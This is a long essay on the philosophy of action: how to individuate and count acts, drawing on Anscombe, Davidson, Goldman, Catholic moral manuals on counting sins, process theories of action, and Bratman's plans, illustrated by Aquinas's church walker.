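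Other true descriptions fall outside this order. The man may also be tapping out a rhythm with the handle, but if asked why, he may reply that he didn't know he was. Philosophers say that an act is intentional *under a description*, and his is intentional under the description "pumping" but not under "tapping out a rhythm". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of Anscombe, gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father.

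Donald Davidson gave the other standard example in 1963. He flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He concludes that he has done one thing and given four descriptions of it, which is the coarse-grained view. The University of Notre Dame's course notes compare this to how we talk about objects, since "the laptop" and "the computer on my desk" can describe the same machine. Davidson later added that we never do more than move our bodies and that the rest is up to nature, so once his finger has moved, he has nothing left to do to alert the prowler.

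Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but says that he didn't care and was only doing his job. She holds that, given this answer, he pumps intentionally and poisons a household knowingly but not intentionally. This doesn't make him innocent. The doctrine of double effect concerns how far it matters that someone foresaw a harm without aiming at it. Anscombe also asks whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying what they are.

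### Goldman's tree of acts

Goldman defends the fine-grained view, on which Davidson did at least four things. Goldman defines an act-type as a property that can be true of someone, such as mowing the lawn, and a particular act as an agent's exemplifying such a property at a time. Two descriptions therefore pick out the same act only if they give the same agent, property and time. Flipping a switch and alerting a prowler are different properties, since people often do one without the other, so Davidson's flipping the switch and his alerting the prowler are different acts.

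Goldman compares acts to the whiteness of a sheet of paper. This whiteness is the sheet's own instance of being white, and it could not exist without the sheet. It is distinct from both the sheet itself and whiteness in general, which other sheets share.

If Davidson performed four acts with one movement, they must be closely connected, and Goldman finds the connection in the word "by". In his example, Ned plays the piano, which puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. The acts form a tree:

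```
Ned puts Dolly to sleep       Ned wakes Molly
                  \               /
                 Ned plays the piano
                          |
           Ned moves his hands and fingers
```

Ned plays the piano by moving his hands, and his playing both puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly. These acts can be drawn as a tree, with each act placed above the one by which he does it. The tree branches above the piano playing because he doesn't wake Molly by putting Dolly to sleep, or put Dolly to sleep by waking Molly. The act at the bottom is a basic act, which Ned does not perform by doing anything else.

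Pfeifer sets out the four ways in which, according to Goldman, a lower act can give rise to a higher one. The lower act may have an effect, as when someone turns on a light by flipping a switch. A rule may apply, as when putting an arm out of a car window counts as signalling a turn. The circumstances may be enough by themselves, as when someone jumps six feet three inches and so outjumps George, who has just jumped six feet. Finally, when someone runs a mile at eight miles an hour, Goldman counts running it at that speed as a further act.

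### Too many acts?

Many people find the fine-grained view absurd because it can count one flick of a finger as a dozen acts. Michael Moore, who also disagrees with Goldman about how to count crimes, objects that the view implies that even the laziest people are very busy. Goldman replies that how busy people are depends on their effort and attention, not on how many acts they perform.

Moore has a better example. John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek. If his kissing her tenderly and his kissing her on the cheek are separate acts, Mary seems to have received at least two kisses. Goldman answers that there is only one case of kissing. There is also one case of kissing tenderly and one of kissing on the cheek, but these are cases of other properties, so we shouldn't count them as additional kisses. The answer works, but on Goldman's view it is then rarely useful to ask how many acts there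 were. We have to ask how many kisses or lies there were. People making moral judgements can accept this, because they usually count lies and thefts rather than acts in general.

A difficulty remains if different descriptions of the person kissed yield different acts. If Mary is both John's wife and Trudy's mother, then John's kissing his wife and his kissing Trudy's mother would be two kissings. Goldman mentions a solution, drawn from Jaegwon Kim, on which the way we describe the people involved doesn't affect how many acts there are. Oedipus's striking the stranger and his striking his father are then one act, since the stranger is his father. But even a fine-grained theorist would then need Anscombe's phrase "under a description" to explain how Oedipus struck his father unintentionally.

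### Different properties, different acts?

Leibniz's law states that if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. Goldman uses the law against the coarse-grained view, on which different descriptions can describe one act. Suppose Ned's playing the piano puts Dolly to sleep and also wakes Molly. If his playing the piano is the same act as his putting Dolly to sleep, then his putting Dolly to sleep wakes Molly. That sounds false, because Dolly's falling asleep plays no part in waking Molly.

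Causes can differ too. John is so tense from quarrelling with his wife that he answers the phone with a very loud "hello". His tension helped to cause his saying "hello" very loudly, but not his saying "hello", which he would have done anyway. Manner can differ as well. A secret agent who identifies himself by saying, for anyone to hear, that he has come to pick up the garbage is signalling secretly but not speaking secretly.

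Moore replies that the puzzling statements are true but odd, like the statement that the most discussed event of the decade caused a great deal of discussion. That statement is odd because it is redundant. Goldman points out that "Ned's putting Dolly to sleep caused Molly to wake" is not redundant, so Moore needs another explanation of its oddity. One plausible explanation is that describing Ned's playing as "putting Dolly to sleep" wrongly suggests that Dolly's sleep helped wake Molly. Similarly, if the mayor who vetoed the budget is also the best baker in town, it is true that the best baker in town vetoed it, but people who hear it put that way will wonder what baking had to do with it.

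The loud "hello" is harder to explain in this way. A coarse-grained theorist can say that John performed one act with several aspects, and that his tension caused only its loudness. Goldman replies that aspects with their own causes are just the fine-grained things he calls acts. Both sides then accept that these aspects exist, and disagree mainly about whether to call them acts.

Goldman also argues from the word "by". John alerts a burglar by turning on a floodlight, but he does not turn on the floodlight by alerting the burglar. If the two were the same act, the relation would have to hold in both directions.

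The philosopher Norvin Richards replied with a comparison to Gerald Ford. Ford was the most powerful American in virtue of being president, and not the reverse, yet the president and the most powerful American were one man. Goldman answers that the acts are like Ford's *being president* and his *being the most powerful American*, which are different, rather than like Ford himself. But the dispute is about whether an act is more like the man or more like his being president.

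Pfeifer questions whether the relation runs only one way. "In raising his arm, he signalled for a turn" and "in signalling for a turn, he raised his arm" can both be true of the same driver, and they seem to differ only in emphasis. Goldman treats "in" and "by" alike, so the example counts against his claim that "by" runs only one way. He could stop relying on "in" and keep "by", but Pfeifer argues that "by" can also run both ways.

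A simpler reply is that "by" doesn't connect acts. We say that John alerted the burglar by turning on the light, not by *his* turning on the light. This suggests that "by" connects two things that are true of John, one of which explains the other. Anscombe needs only an order among descriptions for her series of questions at the pump.

### When does a killing happen?

"The Time of a Killing" (Judith Jarvis Thomson, 1971) raised a problem about acts whose results come late. *Shooting, Killing, and Dying* (Bennett, 1973) presents it as a duel in which A shoots B at dawn and B dies of the wound at dusk. If the shooting is the killing, then A killed B at dawn, while B was still alive, which is absurd. If the killing goes on until dusk, a different absurdity arises if B's bullet killed A instantly at dawn, because A would then have spent the day killing B while dead.

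Fine-grained theorists usually accept that the killing lasted until dusk. Goldman says they could instead hold that the killing ended at dawn and still count it as a different act from the shooting. If he is right, Thomson's problem does not settle which of the two views is correct.

Bennett's solution is that A did only one thing to B in the duel. It was a shooting when he did it at dawn, and it *became* a killing when B died at dusk. An act can acquire a characteristic after it is over, just as a man can become notorious after he dies. A woman gave birth to Richard Wagner in 1813, but nobody could truly have described her act as giving birth to the composer of *Parsifal* until he composed it in about 1880. Similarly, at noon on the day of the duel, the act we now call the killing has already taken place, although A has not yet killed B.

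A critic can object that this only delays the problem, because after dusk it seems true that A killed B at dawn, hours before B died. Bennett accepts that "at dawn" can be the right answer to someone who knows the facts, but allows that it would mislead someone who doesn't. This is easier to accept than the claim that A can still be killing B after A has died.

Others have tried to avoid choosing between the shooting at dawn and the death at dusk as the time of the killing. *When Did the Killing Occur?* argues that we can say when a killing happened, but less precisely than we can for a shooting. We might say only that A killed B that day. Levy (2020), in *Events, processes, and the time of a killing*, attributes the puzzle to the assumption that there must be an event to locate in time, and proposes to solve it by recognising processes as a category separate from events.

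Bennett's account also bears on blame, because it implies that A's act became a killing while A was doing nothing. If Ockham is right that people don't become worse through what they cannot control, A is no worse at dusk than he was at noon, even though we now call what he did a killing.

### Acts inside acts

On an intermediate view, turning on a light is an act that contains another, flipping the switch, which in turn contains moving a finger. Turning on the light and flipping the switch are different acts because only the first includes the bulb's lighting up, but they are not separate, because the second is part of the first.

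On this view, adding an adverb to a description doesn't always make it a description of a new act. Ginet (1990), in *The Individuation of Actions*, treats someone's raising her hand and her slowly raising her right hand as the same act, because the second description only adds detail about the same movement. On this view, therefore, Goldman is right about the light switch and Davidson is right about the tender kiss, and many people would agree.

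Thomson's problem is awkward for the view that a killing has the victim's death as a part, because the killing can then continue after the killer has died. Defenders might reply that this is no stranger than benefiting a nephew by leaving him money in a will, an act that mostly happens after the benefactor's death. Maher objects that Ginet's criteria look ad hoc, as though designed only to avoid the other views' problems. Ulatowski (2008), in *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?*, finds the criteria too loose. If Simpson prepares dinner on Monday and attends a conference two weeks later, the two could form a single larger act on one reading of Ginet's rule for combining acts.

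### One verdict or several

On the coarse-grained view, the man at the pump performs one act, and what we think of it depends on how we describe it. It is harmless as moving an arm, useful as replenishing a water supply, and terrible as poisoning a household. All three descriptions are true, so we need some other reason to let the third decide the verdict. Aquinas's rule that one defect is enough to make an act bad would supply a reason, but applying it to every true description would condemn Oedipus for striking his father as if he had known who the man was.

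The coarse-grained view makes it harder to escape blame by choosing a kinder description. Pfeifer reports a 1970s murder trial of a man who had strangled a woman. A psychiatrist testified that in the man's mind the killing could well have been an act of kindness. The prosecutor answered that "the kindness was the killing". If there was only one act, calling it kind does not give the court a second act to judge.

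On the fine-grained view, each act in the tree can have its own verdict. Goldman imagines owing Smith two dollars and repaying him with a two-dollar bill because Smith loves them. Repaying Smith is a duty, but giving him a two-dollar bill goes beyond duty, so Goldman concludes that these are two acts. A defender of the coarse-grained view can reply that there was one act, which was required as a repayment and generous in the choice of bill. Aquinas likewise allows one act to belong to two moral kinds.

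An act can also inherit its moral status from another act in the same tree. Goldman cites unpublished work on this by Holly Smith. Uttering some words is presumably not wrong in itself, but if someone tells a lie by uttering them, the utterance can inherit the lie's wrongness. If the speaker's breath also frightens away a mosquito, that act belongs to the same tree but does not inherit the wrongness. By the same reasoning, the pumping inherits wrongness from the poisoning, while tapping out a rhythm with the handle does not. It would be a mistake to add up the inherited wrongs, because the man would then be guilty of several wrongs for a single poisoning.

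The Dutchman protects the family by lying to the soldiers at his door. A fine-grained judge can count two acts, a lie that was wrong and a rescue that was right, while a coarse-grained judge can count one act that was wrong as a lie and right as a rescue. But the Dutchman could not have protected the family in that way without lying, so both judges still have to decide whether he should have done it, and they cannot decide that by counting acts. This supports Ginet's opinion, which Ulatowski quotes and disputes, that little else in the philosophy of action depends on how we individuate acts.

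### Counting by normative role

Maher thinks philosophers have focused on how many acts there are and neglected what makes one act differ from another. They have looked at when and where acts occur and what causes what. Maher looks instead at an act's normative role, meaning the entitlements behind it and the entitlements and duties that follow from it.

His model is a hit in baseball. Martin can make a hit only because it is his turn to bat. A fan who ran onto the field and struck the ball would not have made a hit, however well he swung. Once Martin has hit the ball, he may and should run to first base, and the other team should try to get him out. These changes in what the players may and should do make his swing a hit, even if he collapses and never runs.

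Maher extends the idea to acts outside games. Suppose Elizabeth lifts her arm while reading on a couch. She is entitled to do so because it is her arm, and other people may ask her why she did it. A person's state of mind also affects what they must answer for. If someone leaves a stove on by accident, we tell them to be more careful, but if they did it intentionally, we ask what the point was.

In a case designed to distinguish Maher's view from the others, a chess player called David irritates his coach by moving his rook to a square the coach would have advised against. For Davidson, moving the rook and irritating the coach are the same act. Maher counts two acts, because moving the rook changes the position in the game and irritating the coach changes David's relationship with him.

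Maher's proposal is attractive to anyone who counts acts in order to judge them, but it is weakest for that purpose because we must already know what a person has to answer for before we can apply it. That is often what we hoped the count would help us decide. The proposal also leaves some cases open, such as whether Martin's hitting the pitch and his hitting the ball are one act or two. Maher argues that he doesn't have to say, because his thesis concerns what makes acts differ, not which role each act has.

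### What people say when asked

Goldman wants his theory to capture the idea of an act that people have before they study philosophy. Ulatowski tested whether people apply a single such idea to different cases. Seventy-five undergraduates in introductory philosophy classes at Weber State University each read one of two versions of Anscombe's story, assigned at random.

In the first version, Smith's job is to pump water into a house where everyone is healthy. Jones tells him that someone has found a way to contaminate the source with a deadly poison. Smith says he doesn't care and just wants to earn his pay. The occupants drink the water and die. In the second version, the occupants have severe infections and the water contains an antibiotic. Smith is just as indifferent, and the occupants live. Ulatowski asked the students whether Smith's operating the pump and his poisoning the occupants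 (or, in the second version, saving them) were "the same thing" or distinct.

Of the students who read about the poison, 61% said operating the pump and poisoning the inhabitants were the same thing. Of those who read about the antibiotic, 87% said operating the pump and saving the inhabitants were distinct. The difference was statistically significant (χ² = 17.613, p < .001). Smith does the same job with the same attitude in both stories, so neither the coarse-grained nor the fine-grained view fits both sets of answers. In the published version of this research, Ulatowski (2012) concludes that it seems a mistake to assume that one account applies to every case.

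In the dissertation, Ulatowski also takes the results as partial support for replacing Goldman's view with Davidson's. That is hard to accept, since most of the students who read about the antibiotic gave Goldman's answer. The results don't clearly favour Maher's view either. If moving a rook and irritating a coach have different roles, then pumping and poisoning presumably do too, so Maher should expect people to answer "distinct" in both cases.

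The students may not have been counting acts. Ulatowski asked about a "thing" rather than an "act" to avoid a loaded word. Someone who blames Smith might call pumping and poisoning the same thing to reject his excuse, as the prosecutor did in the strangling case. Someone might also call pumping and saving different things because they think he deserves no credit for the cures.

A preliminary second study tested judgements about timing. In its scenario, a city councillor votes on a proposal to allow the sale of handguns to minors, and the public learns of his vote a week later. Participants tended to agree that he offended citizens when he voted for the proposal (mean rating 5.0). In a version where the outcome pleased citizens, the mean was only 2.75 for the statement that he excited them when he voted for it. But as Ulatowski prints that version, the councillor votes *against* the proposal,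 so participants may have rejected the statement simply because it misdescribed his vote.

The pump experiment is sounder, though it used one pair of stories and students from one university. If its result holds more widely, it is a problem for anyone who counts acts before judging them. When people count Smith's acts as they do because they already blame him, their count cannot independently support blaming him.

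### The same stretch of time

The descriptions of the man at the pump all apply to the same stretch of time, but for the church walker, "walking to be admired" is true only of the first part of the walk and "walking to serve God" only of the rest. The coarse-grained view allows two descriptions to pick out one act, but it does not imply that these two do, since neither is true of the whole walk.

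On Goldman's view, walking the first half of the road and walking the second half are two acts because they happen at different times, not because the walker's intention changed. Someone who walks the whole way for God's sake therefore also performs two acts, so the view cannot explain what difference the change of heart made.

Maher opens his article with a joke from Woody Allen's film *Bananas*. A man says that his parents hit him only once in his childhood, starting on 23 December 1942 and stopping in the late spring of 1944. The joke depends on where one beating ends and the next begins. Like others in this debate, Maher then turns to Davidson's example of a single flick of a switch.

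## What holds a long activity together as one action, and what breaks it?

The joke in *Bananas* works because nobody could keep hitting a child for well over a year without stopping to eat and sleep. Catholic theologians had a serious reason to ask whether an interrupted activity counts as one act or many. In the sixteenth century, the Council of Trent taught that Catholics must confess every mortal sin, meaning one grave enough to cut them off from God, and must say what kind it was and how many times they had committed it. A man who had planned revenge on a neighbour all summer, with breaks for meals and the harvest, needed to know whether to confess one sin or many. Theologians therefore included rules for counting sins in the manuals that priests used.

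Slater, in *A manual of moral theology for English-speaking countries*, counts one sin for each "total object", which is something a person wills as a whole and not as part of anything larger. Someone who steals five pounds from one man today and five pounds from another tomorrow wills two such objects and commits two thefts. A seducer who begins with illicit caresses as a step towards sex commits one sin, although the same caresses would be a complete sin if he meant to go no further.

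Slater also counts as many sins as there are *moral interruptions*, breaks that end one act and make whatever follows a new one. He judges what counts as such a break by ordinary people's common sense, not by "the subtle distinctions of the philosopher".

These rules can join many movements into one act. McHugh and Callan's *Moral Theology* (1958) describes a thief who reaches into a money box again and again until he has emptied it. He performs many physical acts but only one moral act. By contrast, Aquinas's church walker makes one movement but performs two moral acts.

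### Intentions that outlast attention

People seldom think about their purpose the whole time they are acting on it. Theologians distinguish three kinds of intention. An *actual* intention is one the person is thinking of now. A *virtual* intention is an earlier one that is no longer in mind but still directs what the person does. A *habitual* intention is an earlier one that the person has never taken back but that does not affect what they are doing now.

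Suppose a woman sets out on a pilgrimage. At her front door she has an actual intention to reach the shrine. An hour later she is thinking only about her blisters, but she takes the left fork because it leads to the shrine, so her intention is virtual. That evening she plays cards at an inn. She still means to reach the shrine, but that intention doesn't influence the game, so it is now only habitual.

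Virtual intention explains how an act can remain one act when the agent's attention wanders. Aquinas says that a traveller need not think of the destination at every step. McHugh and Callan similarly say that a sinner who notices at the start that an act is wrong need not keep noticing it to be guilty. Otherwise a burglar could make himself less guilty by thinking about something else while he broke in.

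Habitual intention is too weak to hold an act together. A man may form a wish at school to hit a certain bully and never retract it. If he hits the bully thirty years later in a quarrel over a parking space, the old wish and the blow do not make one long act.

### What counts as an interruption

Revoking an intention always ends the act. In an example from McHugh and Callan, a man who hates someone in the morning, repents at noon and goes back to hating in the afternoon has committed two sins of hatred.

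Someone can also stop freely without repenting. Suppose a man thinks over a plan to get money dishonestly, deliberately turns his attention to lawful business, and later takes up the plan again. McHugh and Callan count a new sin if the gap was more than momentary. They allow a longer gap when the person did not choose to stop. If a visitor or sleep interrupts someone's hateful thoughts, resuming them is a new sin only after a notable period, for which McHugh and Callan suggest three hours.

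Plans to perform an outward act can survive longer gaps. McHugh and Callan imagine a burglar who decides to rob a house, does nothing towards it and soon forgets the plan. A month later he happens to pass the house, remembers the plan and carries it out. They count two sins, one in planning and one in beginning afresh. They would count only one if he had forgotten for just a few days, or if he had obtained keys or tools for the robbery and kept them for that purpose, even for years.

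The keys could matter for two reasons. They may be evidence that the burglar never gave up his plan, in which case a note in his diary would be equally good evidence. Or getting them may have been the first part of the burglary. McHugh and Callan seem to mean the second, since they say that an outward step can link what came before the gap with what came after.

Slater agrees that sleep, meals and daily work do not break up a settled purpose to commit murder, and that a purpose can remain one sin for years if the person takes steps towards it from time to time. A man who resolves not to pay a debt and keeps to his resolution for years commits one sin, which gets worse the longer it lasts. Slater admits that nobody can say exactly how long a gap must be to break up a purpose, and leaves the matter to "the judgement of a prudent man".

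On Slater's account, a purpose will in time "evaporate" if the agent does not renew it, so the length of a gap matters as evidence of whether the intention still exists. Three hours is a rule of thumb for a priest who cannot see into the penitent's mind, and the intention need not end at exactly that point.

Some omissions remain separate however firmly a person intends them together. Slater describes a priest who leaves for a fortnight's holiday intending to skip the daily prayers he has a duty to say. He commits one big sin in forming that intention and a new sin on each day he carries it out, because each day has its own duty. By contrast, McHugh and Callan say that someone who reads a forbidden book a few pages a day commits one sin. Each person makes one decision and carries it out in daily instalments, so the will is much the same in both cases, but the rules differ. Criminal courts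 also have to decide whether an offence that continues for days breaks the law once or daily.

The manuals also offer a way to count the Dutchman's lie to the soldiers separately, even if he planned it along with the false wall. Slater holds that a wrong means is a separate sin when it differs in kind from the wrong end, as when someone lies in order to steal. If the rule also applied to a lie told for a good end, the lie would count separately from the rescue.

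Aquinas counts differently, since he allows one act to be of two kinds, as when someone steals from a church. McHugh and Callan say that such a theft is, morally, several acts. The difference hardly matters to a penitent, who has to confess both the theft and the sacrilege either way, but it matters a lot for a theory of acts, because McHugh and Callan can count several acts where the person has made one movement and one choice.

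### One choice and many victims

Suppose an anarchist throws a bomb into a crowd and kills twenty people. Slater reports that theologians disagree about whether he has committed twenty sins or one very big one. Slater himself thinks the anarchist committed one sin if he thought of the victims as a single group, but twenty if he thought of each of them and meant to kill each one.

On this view, a killer who sees his victims only as a mass has fewer sins to confess than one who recognises that they are separate people. The number of sins does not measure guilt, so this is not a reason to reject the view. Slater adds that the anarchist must say he killed a number of people with a bomb, because if he said only "I committed homicide", the priest would think he had killed one person.

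McHugh and Callan count three murders when someone kills three people with three separate shots. They also deny that the personal rights of a group's members form a single object, which suggests that they would count the anarchist's victims one by one. But in a case of slander, they let the sinner's thoughts reduce the number of sins. A man who slanders someone in front of ten people commits one sin if he is in a passion and thinks only of the harm he wants to do, not of how many are listening.

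Grisez, in *Christian Moral Principles*, counts acts of the will, meaning choices and the further acts of willing that carry them out. On this count, a gunman who carries out a single choice by machine-gunning fifty people commits one homicide, though newspapers would report fifty killings. A kidnapper may commit dozens of wrong acts in what newspapers would report as one kidnapping, because he has to keep making choices, such as to seize the victim, to send the demand, and to refuse a plea for water.

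Grisez's view has a good reason behind it: each new choice is a chance to stop. A gunman who looks at each of fifty victims before firing has passed up fifty chances, while a man who presses a button once has passed up one. But Grisez also counts acts of willing that carry out an earlier choice. If swinging the gun towards the next group takes a further act of willing, even the machine-gunning may be several acts. To count it as one, Grisez must assume that the gunman's willing continues unbroken from the first shot to the last, and making a single choice does not guarantee that.

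In practice, Grisez accepts it as good enough for penitents to count outward performances by common sense, as most people do, rather than count choices. The priest needs to know the extent of the wrong. Someone in a long adulterous affair should say how long it lasted and roughly how often the couple met, and a drug dealer should estimate how much he sold and how many people he probably harmed. This advice works whichever theory of counting is right. It also suggests that, once a judge knows the extent of the harm, the number of acts mainly shows how often the person decided to do wrong.

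### Things that happened and things that are going on

So far the question has been when a new act begins. Some recent philosophers have asked what sort of thing an act is while it is happening, and their answers affect whether one act could begin badly and end well.

Steward (2015), in *What is a Continuant?*, describes a car that runs smoothly along a motorway and then bumps over neglected minor roads. Steward holds that the car's *travelling* changed from smooth to bumpy, but that the journey did not change. The journey as a whole was never smooth or bumpy. It had a smooth part and a bumpy part, which is no more a change than an apple's being redder on one side.

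The journey is an *event*, a complete thing that has earlier and later parts (philosophers call these *temporal parts*) and properties that do not change. The travelling is a *process*, which goes on for a time and can change while it goes on. Aquinas's surface, part white and part black, represents the church walk as an event. To represent it as a process, we would need an image such as cold water growing hot.

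In *The life of a process*, Stout (2003) compares a process to a person and an event to the person's life. Childhood is part of a person's life but not part of the person, who is wholly present at every age despite changing. Stout thinks that a process likewise persists as a whole and has no temporal parts. We follow it through time as we follow a person, sometimes through stretches in which little seems to happen. For example, a commuter sitting on a station bench is still travelling to work.

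Steward agrees that processes change but disagrees that they lack temporal parts. A tap's dripping can be steady or intermittent only over a period. If we say the dripping was steady at noon, we mean that noon fell within a steady period, much as a curve has a gradient at a point only because of its shape on either side.

Baratella (2020), in *Are there Occurrent Continuants?*, argues that a later version of Stout's argument is circular. Stout describes a street fight that began brutally and became less ferocious, and infers that the same fight was present throughout. But someone who thinks the fight has temporal parts can also say that it changed, meaning that a brutal part came before a less brutal one. If Baratella is right, "his walking was vain and became devout" may mean only that a vain part was followed by a devout part.

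Hornsby (2012), in *Actions and Activity*, uses the word "activity" for something uncountable, like beer. We can count strolls but not strolling, just as we can count bottles of beer but not beer. Suppose Sebastian was strolling through Bologna at 2 a.m. That is true whether he went on for five more minutes or until dawn, so we can't tell from it which stroll he took. A stroll is a stretch of strolling with a start and a finish. If we also counted every shorter stretch within it, we would never know when to stop counting.

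Hornsby uses *directed activity* for activity that is on its way to some outcome, such as painting a picture or walking to church. It ends when the person achieves the outcome, is prevented from achieving it, or changes their mind about it. Halfway there, the church walker gives up his aim of being admired but still intends to get to church. His walking to church therefore continues, while his walking to church *to be admired* stops. We still have to decide which of these descriptions matters for judging him.

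### The main objection to treating acts as processes

Steward also argues that actions are processes. Suppose we see Jones buttering toast and say that the buttering is angry. We can't mean the whole buttering, because it may turn out to have been mostly calm, and we don't seem to have picked out a shorter event with definite limits. So we must be talking about something that is still going on and can change, which Steward takes to be Jones's action.

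Bianchi (2024), in *Challenging the Process View of Action*, accepts that an activity can change as it goes on but denies that the act changes. In 2019 Anne Lorimor, aged 89, climbed to the highest summit of Mount Kilimanjaro. Suppose her climbing was laborious at first and then steady. On Bianchi's view, the climbing changed but her *act* of climbing to the summit did not. Bianchi takes that act to be an event consisting of the climbing together with her arrival at the top.

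Bianchi distinguishes the climbing from the act for two reasons. The climbing could have happened without the act, if Lorimor had turned back just below the summit. The same climbing can also constitute more than one act, such as reaching a lower summit and then the highest one. Bianchi adds that some acts are never in progress. A person who searches for an hour before finding their keys does not spend that hour finding them. In a meeting where keeping one's hand down counts as voting "no", a person can vote without going through any process of voting.

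The objection implies that the church walker may have performed two acts even if his walking was a single process that changed from vain to devout, because one process can constitute more than one act. It does not prove that long acts are events, and Bianchi does not claim that it does. Assuming that Lorimor's climb to the summit is an event would be as circular as assuming that it is a process.

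### Parts of a larger undertaking

A cook who says "I'm breaking eggs because I'm making an omelette" explains one action by another that is already under way. In *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, Speaks (2009) sets out Michael Thompson's argument that explanations of this kind are more basic than those that mention wants or intentions. According to Zheng, in *A New Kind of Action Explanation and The Life of Complex Action*, Thompson treats breaking the eggs as part of making the omelette because of the purpose the breaking serves.

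On this view, the larger thing a person is doing unites the parts of a long action. The cook can answer the door between the second egg and the third and still be making the same omelette. If he swats a fly with the spatula on his way back, the swat is not part of making the omelette, though it falls between two steps that are.

Thompson also holds that every intentional action explains some other action in this way. Speaks points out the odd consequence that anyone who does one thing intentionally does infinitely many things intentionally, because each action explained is itself intentional and so must explain a further one. The walker crosses the square because he is walking to church, crosses the near half of the square because he is crossing the square, and so on. Thompson accepts this consequence. It means that we cannot count acts by listing the parts of an action, and must first settle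 which whole we are counting.

Zheng objects that two actions can explain each other even when neither is part of the other. Suppose the cook warms the plates because he is frying the omelette. Warming the plates is not part of frying the omelette, but both are parts of making lunch. The objection amends Thompson's account but keeps the idea that a larger action unites smaller ones.

A harder problem arises when the larger action fails. In Speaks's example, a man fetches a knife because, he says, he is making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, but there is no jelly in the house. He is not making the sandwich, so his making it can't be why he fetched the knife. He seems to have fetched it because he *wanted* to make one, and if wanting explains what he did when he fails, it presumably does so when he succeeds. Thompson replies that the man might also have failed to get a clean knife, so by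 the same reasoning nobody ever has a reason to fetch a knife, only a reason to try. Speaks doubts that this conclusion is as absurd as Thompson thinks, and adds that Thompson hasn't shown where the original reasoning goes wrong.

Intentions are central to Michael Bratman's account in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He holds that they are usually parts of plans, and he does not treat them as momentary acts of will. Plans persist, so a woman who decides on Monday to visit her sister on Friday need not decide again each morning. They are partial at first, and she fills in the details as she needs them, choosing a train on Wednesday and a present on Thursday. They also resist reconsideration. She will normally reopen the question of whether to go only if something important changes, since a person who reopened every question at every moment would get little done.

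Bratman was explaining intention, but his account suggests a plausible rule for counting acts. Conduct belongs to one action as long as the person is carrying out and filling in one plan, and a new action begins when the person reconsiders the plan and decides afresh. This explains why the burglar's keys matter, because he filled in his plan by getting them and left his decision in place by keeping them. The rule also fits the manuals' view that sleep does not break an action but a minute's repentance does.

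### The church walker's change of heart

Aquinas says that the walker's will changed but not how. The man may have stopped caring what the neighbours think, wondered whether to go home, and decided to go on for God's sake. Or he may never have thought of turning back, and only his reason for going changed. On Bratman's account, the man has two plans in the first case, because he reconsidered whether to go and decided again. In the second case he keeps his plan to get to church, but the plan now serves a different purpose.

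The second version resembles an example that Stout uses for another purpose. A man leaves home and walks to his reserved seat at the back of a train. At first this walk is part of his travelling to work. Once the train starts moving, he continues the same walk down the carriages, but it is no longer part of his travelling to work, because the train is now carrying him there. Stout compares the walk to a hair, which is part of a body until it falls out. Similarly, a walk to church can be part of showing off for half a mile and then part of worship, while remaining one walk.

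We can describe the man's conduct as two acts in sequence, as one process whose moral character changes, or as one larger act of going to church that contains two smaller acts.

Counting two acts in sequence keeps the man's early vanity from spoiling the second half of the walk, but it implies a first walk to church on which he never reached the church. Hornsby and Bianchi make that less odd. Someone can be climbing a mountain without ever having climbed it. Similarly, the man *was walking* to church to be admired, but he never *walked* to church to be admired, because he left that first act unfinished.

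Treating the walk as one changing process makes sense of Ockham's claim that the same walking can be praiseworthy at one time and blameworthy at another. It also suits a companion who judges the man during the walk. It is less useful to someone who judges him afterwards, when we can describe the walk as an event with a vain part and a devout part. Even during the walk, Steward would say that it is devout at a given instant only because that instant falls within a devout stretch. A judge who starts with the process therefore ends up assessing stretches, which are very close to Aquinas's two acts.

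Most people would say the man went to church once, which fits the idea of a larger act containing two smaller ones. But we then have to decide how to judge the larger act. If we apply the one-defect rule to it, his early vanity spoils everything, including the devout half that we separated off to protect it. It is better to say that the man's plan gives going to church its unity. This differs from the physical unity of an unbroken movement, because he could stop to tie his shoe without losing it. It also differs from the moral unity that Aquinas derives from the will, because he could keep it while his purpose went from bad to good. We can then judge the two smaller acts and describe the larger one as mixed.

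### Three harder walks

Suppose the man is serving God from the start but spends a few minutes thinking about lunch. Nobody should count three acts here, and the two-act approach avoids doing so only by relying on virtual intention. His intention to serve God still directs his walking while he thinks about lunch, so the act continues. The other two approaches easily count one act, because he keeps walking and is still going to church. If he enjoys a neighbour's glance but would have walked on in the same way without it, his vanity is a passing thought, which may be a fault in itself but does not direct the walk. If he takes a longer road to pass more neighbours, vanity has begun to direct his walking. If he then returns to his first purpose, anyone who counts acts in sequence has to count three.

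Next, suppose that his vanity fades and his devotion grows over a mile, so slowly that no one, including him, could say when the change came. There could still be two acts without a sharp boundary, just as there can be two hills without a line between them. But he may never have made a new choice. On the account in which a later purpose affects an act only if the person wills the act again for its sake, he would still be walking to be admired when he reached the door, even though by then he would have kept walking if every neighbour had gone home. Grisez faces the same problem because he ties the number of acts to choices and the willing that carries them out. Either one act of will can give way to another without a decision, or a person's purpose can change without a new act. The process view describes this walk best, because it lets us say that his walking grew less vain without saying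 when. It doesn't tell a penitent what number to give, though Slater's prudent man would probably not insist on one.

Finally, suppose that the man never stops wanting to be admired, but halfway along he begins to want to serve God as well. He has not revoked his first intention, stopped walking or reconsidered whether to go, so by the manuals' rules about interruption there is no break. Bratman could say that his plan has gained a second point, and Steward that his walking has gained a second purpose. Ockham would count a new act of will, as he does when Peter remembers that it is Easter. If there are two acts, they overlap, because the vain one lasts the whole way and the devout one only the second half. A larger act of going to church could contain both, but it would not separate them. Dividing the walk at the halfway point no longer separates them either, because he is still vain in the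 second half. Whether his devotion is a second act or only a good feature of a vain one depends on how we count purposes held at the same time.

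## What if the agent has several intentions at the same time?

Two purposes that someone has at the same time can be related in three ways. A man who walks to church both to be admired and to serve God may want one for the sake of the other. For example, he may think that if his neighbours admire his piety they will start coming to church themselves, and he may want that for God's sake. Or the purposes may be independent, and either would have been enough to make him go. Or neither would have been enough alone, because he is lazy, and he goes only because the walk serves both.

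### Testing how two purposes are related

An obvious test is to imagine one purpose gone and ask what he would do. If he wants admiration only as a means of filling the church, he will stop caring about it once he learns that the neighbours are coming anyway. If each purpose is enough alone, he will still walk whichever one we take away, but if they are enough only together, he will stay at home.

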